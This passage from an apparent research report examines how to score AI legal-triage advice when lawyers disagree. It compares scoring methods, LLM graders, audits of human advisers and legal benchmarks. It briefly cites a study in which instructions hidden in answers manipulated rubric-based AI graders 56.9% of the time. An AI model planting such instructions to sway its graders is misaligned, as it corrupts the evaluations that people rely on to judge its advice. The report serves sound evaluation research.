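*To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2024) used a later collection from the same organisation, with about five lawyers per request. It reports that lawyers often see a problem differently, especially when the person describes it imprecisely. Some of this disagreement might disappear if the lawyers could ask the person a question.

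Cost and privacy probably help explain the shortage of such studies. Yang and colleagues valued the legal work for their 30 tasks at about $48,500, although much of it was unpaid. Justice Connect's requests are too sensitive to publish, so other researchers can't simply ask a second panel to read them.

### Which parts of a legal problem are contested?

A legal problem usually contains some questions whose answers lawyers can look up and others they will argue about. The order below is a judgement based on how lawyers normally settle each question, because none of these studies compared all five parts of the same problems.

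| Part of the problem | What usually settles it | How contested it tends to be |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A date in a letter or a time limit in a statute | Rarely |
| Forum (which court, tribunal or agency) | Rules about the type and size of the dispute | Rarely |
| Available help | The provider's current rules | Rarely, but the answer changes often |
| Merits | Law applied to disputed facts and evidence | Often |
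| Strategy | The client's aims, money and tolerance for risk | Very often |

Deadlines have important exceptions. Koref and colleagues give the example of a party who has 15 days to appeal but files on day 16 because their lawyer was in hospital. A formalistic judge would reject the appeal because the statute makes no exception, while another judge might accept it because of the rule's purpose and basic fairness. The start of a time limit can be just as uncertain, for example if nobody knows when a letter arrived.

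Lawyers can disagree about a deadline and still agree on the triage advice. Until day 15, both judges' approaches lead to the same advice: file on time. After day 15, lawyers may disagree about the chance of success, but they would probably agree that the person should get advice immediately, because each further day makes the delay harder to excuse. The disagreement affects urgency mainly when acting by the earliest possible date has a serious drawback, as it did for the worker in section three whose claim would have ended her wage talks.

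The forum is contested when a problem falls between two categories. A courier who wants unpaid holiday pay may need to go to an employment tribunal if she counts as a worker, but may have no such claim if she runs her own business. Her status is also a main point of dispute between her and the company, so the choice of forum depends on the merits of the case.

What help is available is more a question of fact than of legal opinion, but a reference answer can go out of date quickly. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes a pilot with four legal aid programmes in Missouri, whose rules for accepting clients differed widely. Priorities at such programmes can change from week to week as grants end or staff leave. Two lawyers who name different services may have checked at different times, and they could call to find out which one is still taking clients.

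The merits aren't always contested. Someone who borrowed money last year, signed for it and has no defence almost certainly owes it. Even when the merits are contested, the urgency can be clear, as with the tenant's hearing date in section one.

Strategy leaves the most room for disagreement. The gardener's lawyer might tell him to settle, while a colleague might tell him to sue because otherwise other customers will hear that he doesn't pursue money he is owed. But some strategic advice is close to unanimous, and hardly any lawyer would tell him to ignore court papers.

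## How can advice be scored when experts disagree?

An auditor can score advice against the experts' most common answer, a range of acceptable answers, or the full spread of their answers. The same advice can score 0 by one method and 1 by another. For advice on urgency, the range of acceptable answers is probably the best main standard, provided the auditor also reports what a system could score by guessing.

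### Ten lawyers and two systems

Suppose a tenant moved out of a flat two months ago. A friend passes on a three-week-old letter in which the former landlord demands £1,500 for a damaged floor and threatens to go to court. The tenant wants to know how soon he needs legal help. Of ten lawyers, six say today, because court papers may already have gone to his old address. Three say within a week, because the letter only threatens a claim. One says he doesn't need to do anything unless court papers arrive.

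System A tells him to get help within a week. System B gives probabilities of 0.5 for today, 0.4 for within a week and 0.1 for not at all. The table shows both systems' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that need a single answer use System B's most probable one, "today".

| Method | What it measures | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Match with the most popular answer | 0 | 1 |
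| Acceptable range | Match with any answer at least two lawyers gave | 1 | 1 |
| Dropping disputed cases | Nothing, because the case is left out | – | – |
| Random expert | Chance of matching one lawyer picked at random | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each expert left out in turn | Share of lawyers the system equals or beats | 0.40 | 1 |
| Full spread of opinion | Overlap with the lawyers' split | 0.30 | 0.90 |
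| Dawid and Skene | Probability that the answer is the true one | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Uncertain reference answer | Probability that most support in the profession goes to this answer | 0.17 | 0.81 |

### One right answer, several or none

The majority label gives a system a score of 1 if its answer matches the most popular one and 0 otherwise. It is simple and works even with a panel of three. But it treats a 6–3–1 split like a unanimous vote, and System A gets the same zero for "within a week" as it would for "not at all". If two of the six lawyers switched to "within a week", that answer would lead by five votes to four and the two systems would swap scores.

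With an acceptable range, a system scores 1 if its answer is in an agreed set. The auditor could include every answer that at least two of the ten lawyers gave, but this would only be a guess at what the lawyers would accept. The six who said "today" may consider a week's wait either reasonable or negligent. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares making raters choose one option with letting them select every option they find reasonable. The second method would show whether the six would accept a week's wait. It can also change which automatic grader looks best. Nagl cites a finding that graders chosen for how well they matched raters' forced single choices performed up to 31% worse.

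The cost of a range is that it makes guessing more successful. On a four-level scale, a random guess hits a single correct level 25% of the time and a two-level range 50% of the time. An auditor can correct for this in the same way that kappa does:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A system that is right 70% of the time on single levels gets a corrected score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.6. With two-level ranges, it would need to be right 80% of the time to get the same score, because (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6.

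A system can score much better than random guessing by always choosing a middle level of urgency. In the ChatGPT Health study, the accepted range for 28 of the 30 edge cases included "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A system that gave this answer every time would have been right in 93% of them. An auditor should therefore report clear cases and edge cases separately, and publish the system's score next to the best score possible from giving the same answer to every case.

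Dropping disputed cases avoids having to choose a reference answer for them. If the auditor keeps only cases where at least 75% of the experts agree, the tenant's case drops out and the remaining reference answers are fairly secure. But the dropped cases may be the ones where systems do worst. In the French study by Floro and colleagues, the best system wrongly identified an article as applied by the court in 8.4% of the negative cases where the two experts agreed and 14.3% of the disputed ones. An audit without the disputed cases would have produced a rate of 8.4% instead of the overall 11.7%. It would also have understated how overconfident the system was, since the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 0.15 on agreed cases and 0.30 on disputed ones.

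Excluding cases for reasons other than disagreement can also change how hard a test is. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) needed the separate opinions of three dermatologists, but the structure of the public data made these hard to reconstruct, so only 78 of 318 suitable cases remained. The dermatologists had been less confident about these 78 cases than about the 240 excluded ones, and their opinions varied more. The exclusions therefore probably made the test harder, whereas dropping disputed cases makes a test easier.

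### Comparing the system with individual experts

Another method scores an answer by the share of experts who gave it, which is the chance that it matches the answer of an expert picked at random. System A scores 0.30 and System B scores 0.60. The score reflects some of the disagreement among the experts, since "not at all" would score only 0.10.

No answer to this case could score above 0.60, so the scores are hard to interpret without a benchmark. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that even an expert can rarely score highly unless the reference answers are very certain. One remedy is to compare how much a system disagrees with the experts to how much they disagree with each other. The measure in *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, is based on this comparison. Two lawyers picked at random from the ten disagree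 60% of the time. System A disagrees with a random lawyer 70% of the time, so a simple version of the ratio is 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17. For System B it is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. A ratio below 1 means that the system disagrees with the lawyers less than they disagree with each other.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a stricter comparison to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. They leave out one expert at a time and check whether the system or the absent expert agrees more with the others. When one of the lawyers who said "today" is left out, the remaining nine split 5–3–1. The absent lawyer matches five of them and System A matches three, so the lawyer wins. System A ties with each of the three lawyers who gave its own answer and beats the one who said "not at all". Since ties count as success, System A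 does at least as well as four of the ten lawyers. System B, which answered "today", does at least as well as all ten.

Over a whole set of cases, let s be the share in which the system does at least as well as a particular expert, and e the share in which the expert does at least as well as the system. The system beats that expert if the data show, with statistical significance, that:

s > e − ε

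A system passes the test if it beats at least half of the experts. The allowance ε reflects that a model is cheaper than a person, and Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the humans are experts. A system with s = 0.75 could then beat an expert with e = 0.90. This may be sensible when the aim is to save money on labelling data, but it is hard to defend for advice to a tenant who could lose his case, so a safety audit should set ε to zero.

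The test needs only about three experts and 50 to 100 cases, and at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. But Calderon and colleagues prove that a system that always gives the majority answer gets a perfect score when the answers are categories. Their method therefore has the same blind spot as the majority label. When the answers are numbers, the experts' average scores best. For the tenant, that would be some time between today and next week that no lawyer recommended.

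The original test is meant for data in which the same people rate every case, which legal organisations rarely have. At Justice Connect, for example, different lawyers read different requests. *AltRA-Test* (2026) works with changing panels. It repeatedly draws a panel for each case, replaces one human answer with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the panel falls. If System A's answer replaced a random lawyer's answer in the ten-lawyer panel, average agreement between pairs would fall from 40% to 38%. System B's answer, "today", would raise it to 44%. In tests on 20 datasets, models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

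### Scoring the whole spread of opinion

The methods so far give System B no credit for recognising that lawyers are divided. A system that was certain of "today" would get the same scores. To reward the probabilities themselves, an auditor can measure how much they overlap with the lawyers' split. For each answer, take the smaller of the system's probability and the share of lawyers who chose it, then add these up:

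System B: 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9

System A puts all its probability on "within a week", so its overlap is 0.3. A system that put all its probability on "today" would get 0.6.

This method uses the most information but also needs the most data. If 60% of all lawyers would say "today", a panel of ten would produce between four and eight such votes about nine times out of ten. The difference between System B's 0.5 and the panel's 0.6 is therefore not meaningful in a single case, though it could be over a hundred cases. The method also rewards copying the experts' mistakes. If the lawyer who said "not at all" had misread the letter, a system would lose marks for correctly giving that answer no weight.

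Most chatbots don't report probabilities. An auditor could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but a user who sees only one answer wouldn't learn from it that lawyers disagree. A chatbot that told one tenant in ten to do nothing would match this panel very well, but the tenants told to do nothing wouldn't know that nine of the ten lawyers would have advised them to get help.

### Modelling the experts' reliability

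In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model that infers the true answers and the reliability of each rater together. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority votes. From these it estimates how often each expert gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable experts, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. For one case:

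P(answer t is true) ∝ π(t) × θ₁(t, a₁) × θ₂(t, a₂) × …

Here π(t) is the share of all cases in which t is the correct answer, and θ₁(t, a₁) is the probability that the first expert answers a₁ when the correct answer is t.

Suppose each of the ten lawyers gives the true answer 70% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 15% of the time, and that the three answers are equally common. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its answer against either of the others by 0.70 / 0.15 = 4.7. "Today" leads "within a week" by three votes, so it is about 100 times as likely, and its probability under the model is 99%.

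The same votes could produce a very different result. Suppose that on other cases the three lawyers who said "within a week" were right 90% of the time and the other seven 50% of the time, with their errors split equally between the wrong answers. The model would then give "within a week" a probability of 99%, and System A would score 0.99.

That is useful if some members of the panel are careless. But the model assumes that every case has one true answer and that experts make their mistakes independently. A contested question violates the first assumption and probably the second. With no answer key, the model estimates each expert's reliability from how well their answers fit with everyone else's, so a lawyer who consistently takes a defensible minority view gets rated unreliable. The near-certain result for the tenant comes from these assumptions, since four of the ten lawyers disagreed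 with "today".

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, account for uncertainty about the correct answer when they score an AI system. In their case study on skin conditions, several dermatologists may each list more than one possible diagnosis. The researchers use these opinions to generate many plausible reference answers, score the system against each and average the results. According to Warwick Business School's *Model Evaluations under Uncertain Ground Truth*, an abstract for a talk on this approach, ignoring the uncertainty makes a system look better than it is.

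A simplified version for the tenant's case treats the ten lawyers as a sample of the profession. If every possible split of opinion was equally plausible before the lawyers answered, the chance of being the most common answer among all lawyers is 81% for "today", 17% for "within a week" and 2% for "not at all". System B's answer scores 0.81 instead of the full mark it would get under the majority label.

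This score is less misleading for a small panel, but if a hundred lawyers split 60–30–10, it would be nearly the same as a score based on the majority label. An auditor who thinks the minority's advice is also acceptable still needs a range of scores.

Ignoring disagreement also causes errors in systems that give a set of possible answers. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) examines a technique that makes these sets just large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. When the technique used voted labels for skin conditions and aimed for 72%, the rate at which the sets covered the experts' opinions fell short of that target by 10% on average.

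### Grading whether the advice is defensible

Counting votes ignores the lawyers' reasons. The lawyer who told the tenant to wait may have overlooked the old address, or may know that the local court would have to send the papers elsewhere. An auditor could instead ask whether a competent lawyer could give this advice for good reasons.

German law takes this approach by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued answer wrong. Nagl traces the rule to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court about exams that control access to a profession. Examiners can still give a weakly argued solution fewer points than a strong one. German courts fully review whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they leave the examiner more freedom to judge how persuasive the answer was.

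A rubric, which is a list of criteria written for one task, can apply the same idea to advice. For the tenant, it could give credit for these points:

1. The advice mentions that court papers may have gone to the old address.
2. It tells him how to check, and to do so today.
3. It gives a time for getting legal help that fits what it said about the court papers.
4. It tells him what to do if he finds that a claim has started.

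An answer would earn all four if it said, "See an adviser within a week, but ask the new occupants today whether anything has come from a court, and get help immediately if it has." A well-explained "today" could also earn all four. If System A says only "within a week", it earns almost nothing, although it gives the same triage level as the first answer.

A rubric is harder to write when an early decision determines what comes next. Suppose the first question is whether a claim may already have started, worth four points, and the second is how to respond to it, worth six. A system that defensibly concludes that no claim has started never reaches the second question. If the grader scores it out of ten, it loses six points for skipping a step it didn't need. If the grader scores it out of four, a short answer can get full marks. Nagl recommends that the examiner write a separate path for each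 defensible decision and decide in advance how to make the totals comparable.

German law also forbids examiners from counting the same error twice. If a candidate wrongly decides that no claim has started, the examiner judges the later steps by whether they follow from that decision. An audit can use this rule to score reasoning but not safety. An exam answer harms nobody, but the tenant may lose in court because the system reasoned consistently from its mistake and told him to wait. A panel should therefore also list, before the test, any advice that no competent lawyer would give. A system that gives such advice should fail the case, however good its reasoning is.

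Nobody has tested whether automatic graders can apply the defensibility rule. Nagl searched for studies up to October 2026 and found none that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or on errors that follow from an earlier one. Two studies he reviews give some reason for concern. In a Thai study of bar exam essays, three examiners disagreed about how to grade some answers where the regulation was silent. Of 26 language models, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none matched the minority's, which was also defensible. In a German benchmark, a model that graded against a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different line of reasoning.

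### When a hedged answer is right

An accurate answer to a contested question will often be hedged, but some evaluations count hedging as an error. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use a language model to judge legal answers and instruct it to mark an answer incorrect if it gives no clear bottom line. In one of their examples, the reference answer is "Yes, if the claimant files within thirty days", and "It depends on the facts" is to be marked incorrect.

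That mark is fair because the answer doesn't say which facts matter. But "It depends on whether the claimant files within thirty days" means nearly the same as the reference answer, and a strict grader could fail it under the same instruction. The evaluation does allow some caution, since it treats declining as the better response when the documents the system received don't contain the answer.

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested eight systems on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk for certain uses, listed in Annex III. One question was whether an AI system for a listed use is high-risk if it only removes duplicate information, and another was whether it is high-risk if it only detects patterns in decisions. Under the scoring criteria, only a clear "no" passes, and "not necessarily" fails. The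 tested systems failed in 45 of 48 judgements on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these results may partly reflect the annotator's preference for decisive answers.

The hedge was arguably more accurate than the expected answer. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a limited task, but not if they profile people. This exception appears in a sample conversation that precedes every question in the benchmark's harder version. A plain "no" would mislead a company whose software removes duplicates while profiling job applicants. The best answer would be "usually not, but yes if it profiles people".

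Another question in the same benchmark drew a less useful hedge. A company wants to use a language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email, and asks whether it needs to keep logs. One system replied that this "would not normally be high-risk unless it falls within a high-risk category", which is true of almost anything. The company had described its use, so the system should have applied the categories to it.

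A hedge is accurate if the answer really depends on a missing fact or an unsettled point of law, and the advice specifies which one. It is evasive if the user has already supplied the fact or the condition is too vague to check. For the tenant, "It depends on your circumstances, so consult a lawyer" would be evasive, while "It depends on whether the landlord has already gone to court, so find out today" would be accurate, and he could act on it.

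Triage advice should say when to act, even when it is accurately hedged. If the advice depends on a missing fact, an auditor can score it by checking what it recommends under each possible answer. For example, advice to a tenant who may have received court papers should send him to a lawyer at once if he finds them, and still give him a sensible time to act if he doesn't. The system should get full credit only if both recommendations are acceptable and it has told him what to do until he knows.

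The scoring rule also affects which systems do well. If a hedge and a wrong answer both score 0, guessing can only raise a system's score. A rule that gives 1 for a match, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an accurate hedge makes guessing riskier. Against a lawyer picked at random, "today" would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and "within a week" would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than the 0 for saying honestly that lawyers disagree.

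### Language models as graders of legal answers

Language models can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but their agreement with lawyers varies widely. It seems to depend mostly on whether the model receives criteria written for the specific task. In one of the studies Nagl reviews, open models graded German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or rubric, and their grades barely correlated with human grades. In another, giving GPT-5 the sample solution and grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, on a measure similar to kappa. However, the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

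Detailed criteria don't always prevent an automatic grader from making serious mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that decides public procurement appeals. All three failed the written judgment. The official committee gave them between 8 and 37 points out of 100, according to Nagl, while a model grader with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them between 85 and 90. The committee had failed the judgments for fundamental errors that the model grader didn't treat as decisive. Three judgments are a small sample, and the candidates were 2025 models, but a grader that makes this kind of mistake could also pass dangerous advice.

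Some graders break an answer into separate claims instead of using a reference. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) had a model split answers about contracts into single points, label each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and list any important omissions. The resulting relevance scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.37 and 0.35 on two datasets, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for the best alternative, but still left most of the variation in the lawyers' scores unexplained. Splitting the answers also raised the lawyers' agreement on correctness from 0.77 to 0.88.

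In a benchmark of legal research, models agreed with the majority of three attorneys more closely (kappa of 0.71 to 0.73) than the attorneys agreed with each other (0.64). Nagl points out that these figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote is usually easier to match than a single attorney. A model that graded Swiss law exams against a reference answer passed the test by Calderon and colleagues, which avoids this problem, but the three experts in that comparison agreed with each other only moderately (0.49).

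High agreement can also mean only that the grading model applies the criteria as written. In the AI Act benchmark, a human reviewer agreed with the automatic grader on all 50 sampled decisions. But the grader was instructed never to question the criteria, and the review checked whether it had applied them properly. If a criterion requires a clear "no", a perfectly reliable grader will fail every answer that accurately says "not necessarily".

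Language models are therefore better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a reply names a date or sends the tenant to a lawyer, and an auditor can check a sample of their answers. Lawyers should judge whether unexpected advice is defensible, at least until someone has tested automatic graders on such advice. The auditor should also check for manipulation, since Nagl cites a study in which attacks using instructions hidden in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time against graders that used rubrics.

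## What have tests of legal advice measured so far?

Tests of legal advice have mostly measured whether the advice was legally correct or the work was competent. A few also rated potential harm or checked whether the answer referred the person to a lawyer. None of the tests' headline results shows how often the advice told people to act soon enough.

### Audits of human advisers

Between 1997 and 1999, the legal aid scheme in England and Wales ran a pilot that paid solicitors' firms and non-profit agencies to advise on civil problems such as debt and housing. Almost all of the agencies' staff were non-lawyers. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) compared the work of 43 agencies with that of 100 solicitor organisations.

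Seven solicitors, chosen from 170 applicants and experienced in both solicitors' firms and advice agencies, read closed case files. They marked each from 1 (non-performance) to 5 (excellence), with 3 for "threshold competence". With no answer key, two advisers could handle the same problem differently and both pass. This was useful because the two sectors worked differently. If a client brought in a court summons for a debt, an agency adviser might review all the client's debts and negotiate with several creditors, while a solicitor was more likely to advise on that one debt.

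| Mark | Non-lawyer agencies | Solicitors |
|---|---|---|
| Excellence | 13% | 3% |
| Competence plus | 28% | 21% |
| Threshold competence | 34% | 52% |
| Inadequate | 24% | 21% |
| Non-performance | 1% | 4% |

Of the agencies' files, 41% were above threshold competence, compared with 24% of the solicitors' files. A quarter of the files in each group fell below it. After adjustment for factors such as the type of work and the time spent, solicitors' files were more likely to fall below the threshold, but that finding depends on the statistical model. The agencies' work cost about twice as much per case, mainly because they spent longer on it.

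The researchers dealt with disagreement between reviewers mostly through training and statistics. The reviewers trained for two days, marking files first together and then alone. During the study, a second reviewer marked about a quarter of the files. The statistical analysis also adjusted for who had marked each file, which corrects for a reviewer who is always strict. This adjustment can't establish which mark a particular file deserved if two reviewers differ for good reasons. A comparison between two large groups of files doesn't require that, but an audit that tells a developer which answers were wrong does.

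The reviewers knew which kind of organisation had produced each file, because anonymising so many documents wasn't practical. As solicitors, they might have favoured their own profession, but they rated solicitors' files lower than the others. Peer review is still used for legal aid work. The Legal Aid Agency's *Independent Process Document v.8* reports more than 6,600 reviews in England and Wales since 2005.

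Moorhead and colleagues also ran a test closer to a triage audit. They trained four people from acting and market research to pose as clients with problems involving debt, employment, housing or personal injury, and sent them to 45 of the organisations. The advisers had agreed to such visits but didn't know when one was happening. The mock clients reported what they had been told, and the peer reviewers judged whether the advice was accurate and suited the client's situation. The study left out immigration and welfare benefits because an adviser might have phoned the government department and found that the client didn't exist.

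These visits raised more concerns about the non-lawyer agencies than about the solicitors, the opposite of what the file reviews found. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a plausible reason for it is that the visits tested the first interview, which volunteers often conducted at the agencies, while the files mostly showed the work of paid specialists. The first interview is also when someone has to notice that a deadline is close. An organisation's scores for finished casework may therefore be a poor measure of how well it does triage.

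The best-known later study is IFF Research's *Understanding the consumer experience of will-writing services*, published in 2011. The Legal Services Board and two other bodies wanted to learn from it whether unregulated will-writing companies did worse work than solicitors. Its "shadow shoppers" were real consumers who wanted a will. According to the Law Society Gazette, 40 were to use a solicitor, 40 were to use a will-writer and 20 were to write their own.

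The volunteer experts who assessed the wills were half solicitors and half will-writers, so neither profession set the standard alone. But if the two professions disagree about what a good will contains, an even split doesn't resolve the disagreement, and a single pass or fail grade hides it.

The Law Society Gazette reports that one in five of the wills prepared by solicitors failed, the same proportion as for will-writing companies. With about 40 wills in each group, the margin of error is around 12 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that the two were equally good. The wills that people made themselves did worst. Solicitors Journal's *Consumer panel backs regulation for all will writers* reports that half of the 24 failed on quality and four weren't validly signed and witnessed.

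The reasons wills failed included problems with legality and not meeting the client's requirements. An expert can check legality against a statute, but needs to know what the client wanted to judge whether the will met their requirements. Using real consumers helps here, since a panel can't ask a fictitious client what they meant. The Legal Services Board later named failure to reflect the client's intentions as one of the main problems.

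### What people ask chatbots

The tests of AI systems use very different questions, so it helps to know what people with legal problems type into a chatbot. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people that the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16%) had used a chatbot for help, and 77 of those shared their conversations.

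Many of the conversations were about faulty goods, rent, deposits, dismissal or debt. People asked what their rights were, what to expect in court and where to take a complaint. Many also asked the chatbot to draft or improve a letter, and some wanted reassurance. One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and wanted it in "normal person language", and another asked whether their solicitor's conduct was normal.

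JUSTICE doesn't list "how soon do I need to act?" among the kinds of help people sought, but their problems could still be urgent. One person had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months before, and asked for a script to use on the phone. A chatbot could write an excellent script without mentioning that the person should find out today what the bailiff is allowed to do next. An audit that asks directly about urgency would miss this kind of failure, because the question itself prompts the system to consider urgency.

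People chose which conversations to share, so the 77 may not be typical. JUSTICE also hasn't yet assessed the chatbots' replies. The chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources of help on average, and only 6% relied on AI alone. A bad answer may therefore do less harm than if the chatbot were the only adviser, provided the person consults the other sources in time.

### Audits of real sessions

Legal organisations that run their own chatbots can audit what users typed and how the chatbots replied. Two such audits come from Keith Porcaro's classes at Duke University's law school.

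The first test was of LIA, a chatbot on the website of Legal Aid of North Carolina. According to its *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025), LIA draws only on documents that staff have vetted and answers "I don't know" when a question falls outside them. That makes false information less likely, but leaving a question unanswered isn't always safe. The overview lists "I got go cort what i do" as an example of a typical query. If the hearing is tomorrow, an "I don't know" with no phone number could harm that person as much as a wrong answer.

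In *Audit Report for Legal Information Assistant (LIA)*, Porcaro (2025) and his students examined the chatbot's first six months of user sessions and recommended improvements. Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) launched a new version that November, so the audit no longer describes the current product. Users can also rate LIA's replies from one to five stars, but these ratings are a poor substitute for an audit because most users can't tell whether the advice is right. LIA often gets high ratings for sympathetic replies to people who write that they feel overwhelmed.

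The second audit, *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot* (Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues, 2026), covers a chatbot for people with a family law or probate case in Nevada and no lawyer. It added a rating scale. Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that the class rated answers from 1,462 sessions on five levels. The top level, "helpful and actionable", was for correct answers with a next step the user could take. The bottom level, "harmful", was for incorrect or misleading answers that might harm a user who followed them. About 46% of the answers reached the top level, 1% were harmful, and about 53% fell on the three levels in between.

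The 1% comes from about 15 sessions, so it depends heavily on how reliable the raters were. If they wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, they would find a 1% harm rate in a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer. They could also have missed harmful answers, for example because the user left out a fact that made the advice dangerous. Duke Law's summary doesn't include how often the raters agreed.

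The definition of harm is also narrower than it seems. Suppose a parent asks which form to use to change a custody order and mentions that the other parent has threatened the children. A reply that names the right form is neither incorrect nor misleading, so it might not count as harmful, even though the parent needs help today. The auditors seem to have noticed this problem, since they recommended that the chatbot get better at detecting high-risk situations and that it suggest calling 911 or child protective services.

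Porcaro argues that AI advice should be compared with the other help people could get, not with a perfect answer. In the English study, a quarter of the files from paid human advisers fell below threshold competence, which gives some idea of how good that help is. But the study used a different scale from Duke's, and nobody has put the same questions to the Nevada chatbot and a court help desk.

### Three raters and twelve answers

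A small panel can examine each answer in more detail. Georgia Appleseed's *We Tested the AI Chatbots Georgia Parents Are Already Using* reports a pilot by a group that helps families in disputes with schools. The group gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini four questions based on real conversations, such as one about a child facing a long suspension. A staff attorney, an advocate and an AI model scored the 12 answers with the chatbots' identities hidden. They rated legal accuracy, how easily the parent could act on the advice, referrals to a lawyer, plain language, caveats and the risk of harm.

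Individual raters flagged five of the 12 answers as potentially harmful, meaning that the advice could lead a parent to lose a legal right, weaken their case or miss a deadline. Three of the five came from ChatGPT and one each from Claude and Gemini. This definition suits triage better than Nevada's because it includes missed deadlines, but the published count doesn't show how many flags were for missed deadlines.

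The count also depends on what happens when raters disagree. If one flag is enough, a careful rater can catch a danger that the others missed, but false alarms add up. Suppose each of three raters wrongly flags a safe answer 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9³ = 0.27

That would produce about three false alarms in a set of 12 safe answers. Requiring two of the three raters to agree would cut this to an average of about one for every three such sets, but it would discard a warning that only the attorney was qualified to give. With 12 answers, it would be easy to publish each flag with the rater's reason, so readers could judge for themselves.

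Georgia Appleseed describes a client who had used ChatGPT after her son's school suspended him for ten days. She received an assessment that the school had probably broken federal disability law and a draft letter threatening legal action. The group thought the legal claim was wrong and that the letter could have soured her relationship with her son's teachers. She didn't send it, and he was back at school the following week. ChatGPT had recommended a step that was premature and hard to take back, and an urgency score alone wouldn't have caught that.

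Only this test clearly scored where people should go for help. The attorney's most common comment was that the chatbot should have told the parent to seek legal help, and the group thinks the correct answer in all four scenarios includes a referral. A chatbot that sent everyone to a lawyer would therefore always meet this criterion. Georgia Appleseed serves about 300 families a year, while Georgia's schools suspend or expel more than 130,000 students, so most parents who followed such advice would have to find help elsewhere. The group isn't a neutral judge of when a referral is necessary, because it has its own chatbot that refers people to the group.

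Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes a study in which justice professionals rate AI answers to real people's questions, including questions about landlord-tenant problems, and explain their ratings aloud as they go. These explanations may be as useful as the scores, because they could show whether two experts disagree about the law or about how much risk a tenant should take. The description doesn't include results.

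### Benchmarks for legal work

Larger tests usually score systems against prepared answers or criteria. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) gave 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers who couldn't use generative AI. Law firms had supplied the questions and the reference answers. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

The scores combine accuracy (50%), citations to good legal sources (40%) and presentation (10%). At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who had written it, and Vals AI averaged their marks. A third evaluator reviewed only scores of zero. For accuracy, a 3 meant a correct answer, a 2 meant minor errors and a 1 meant errors serious enough to make the whole answer unreliable. If one evaluator gave a 3 and the other a 1, the average was 2, the score for minor errors,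 even though neither evaluator had given that score.

The lawyers lost some marks for giving short answers. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%, while the lawyers gave a narrower answer with a weak citation and scored 18%. On another question, about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, partly because some answered it as a real estate question.

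The Vals questions come from professionals who already know what they need to find out, and each question specifies which law to search. A person with a bailiff at the door doesn't know what to ask or which law to search. A system could answer all 200 questions correctly and still fail to identify that a tenant has a hearing on Tuesday.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can get the facts from a client. Its 461 cases are based on Chinese and US court opinions. An AI model plays the client and is given only what the client believes, which is often wrong or incomplete. The model being tested has up to ten turns to ask questions and then writes a legal analysis. Other models grade it against the court's findings and criteria written by legal experts. GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, scoring 0.837 out of 1 for covering the facts but only 0.562 for legal reasoning.

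This gap was especially large in one dispute about performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and wrote nothing the conversation didn't support, but it scored 10% for how it treated those facts and zero for resolving the legal issues. The client believed the employer had underpaid their wages, and the model based its analysis on that theory. It should first have checked whether a contract or policy promised the bonus at all, whether the figure on the pay slip was a commitment to pay, and whether a later, affiliated employer was a separate company.

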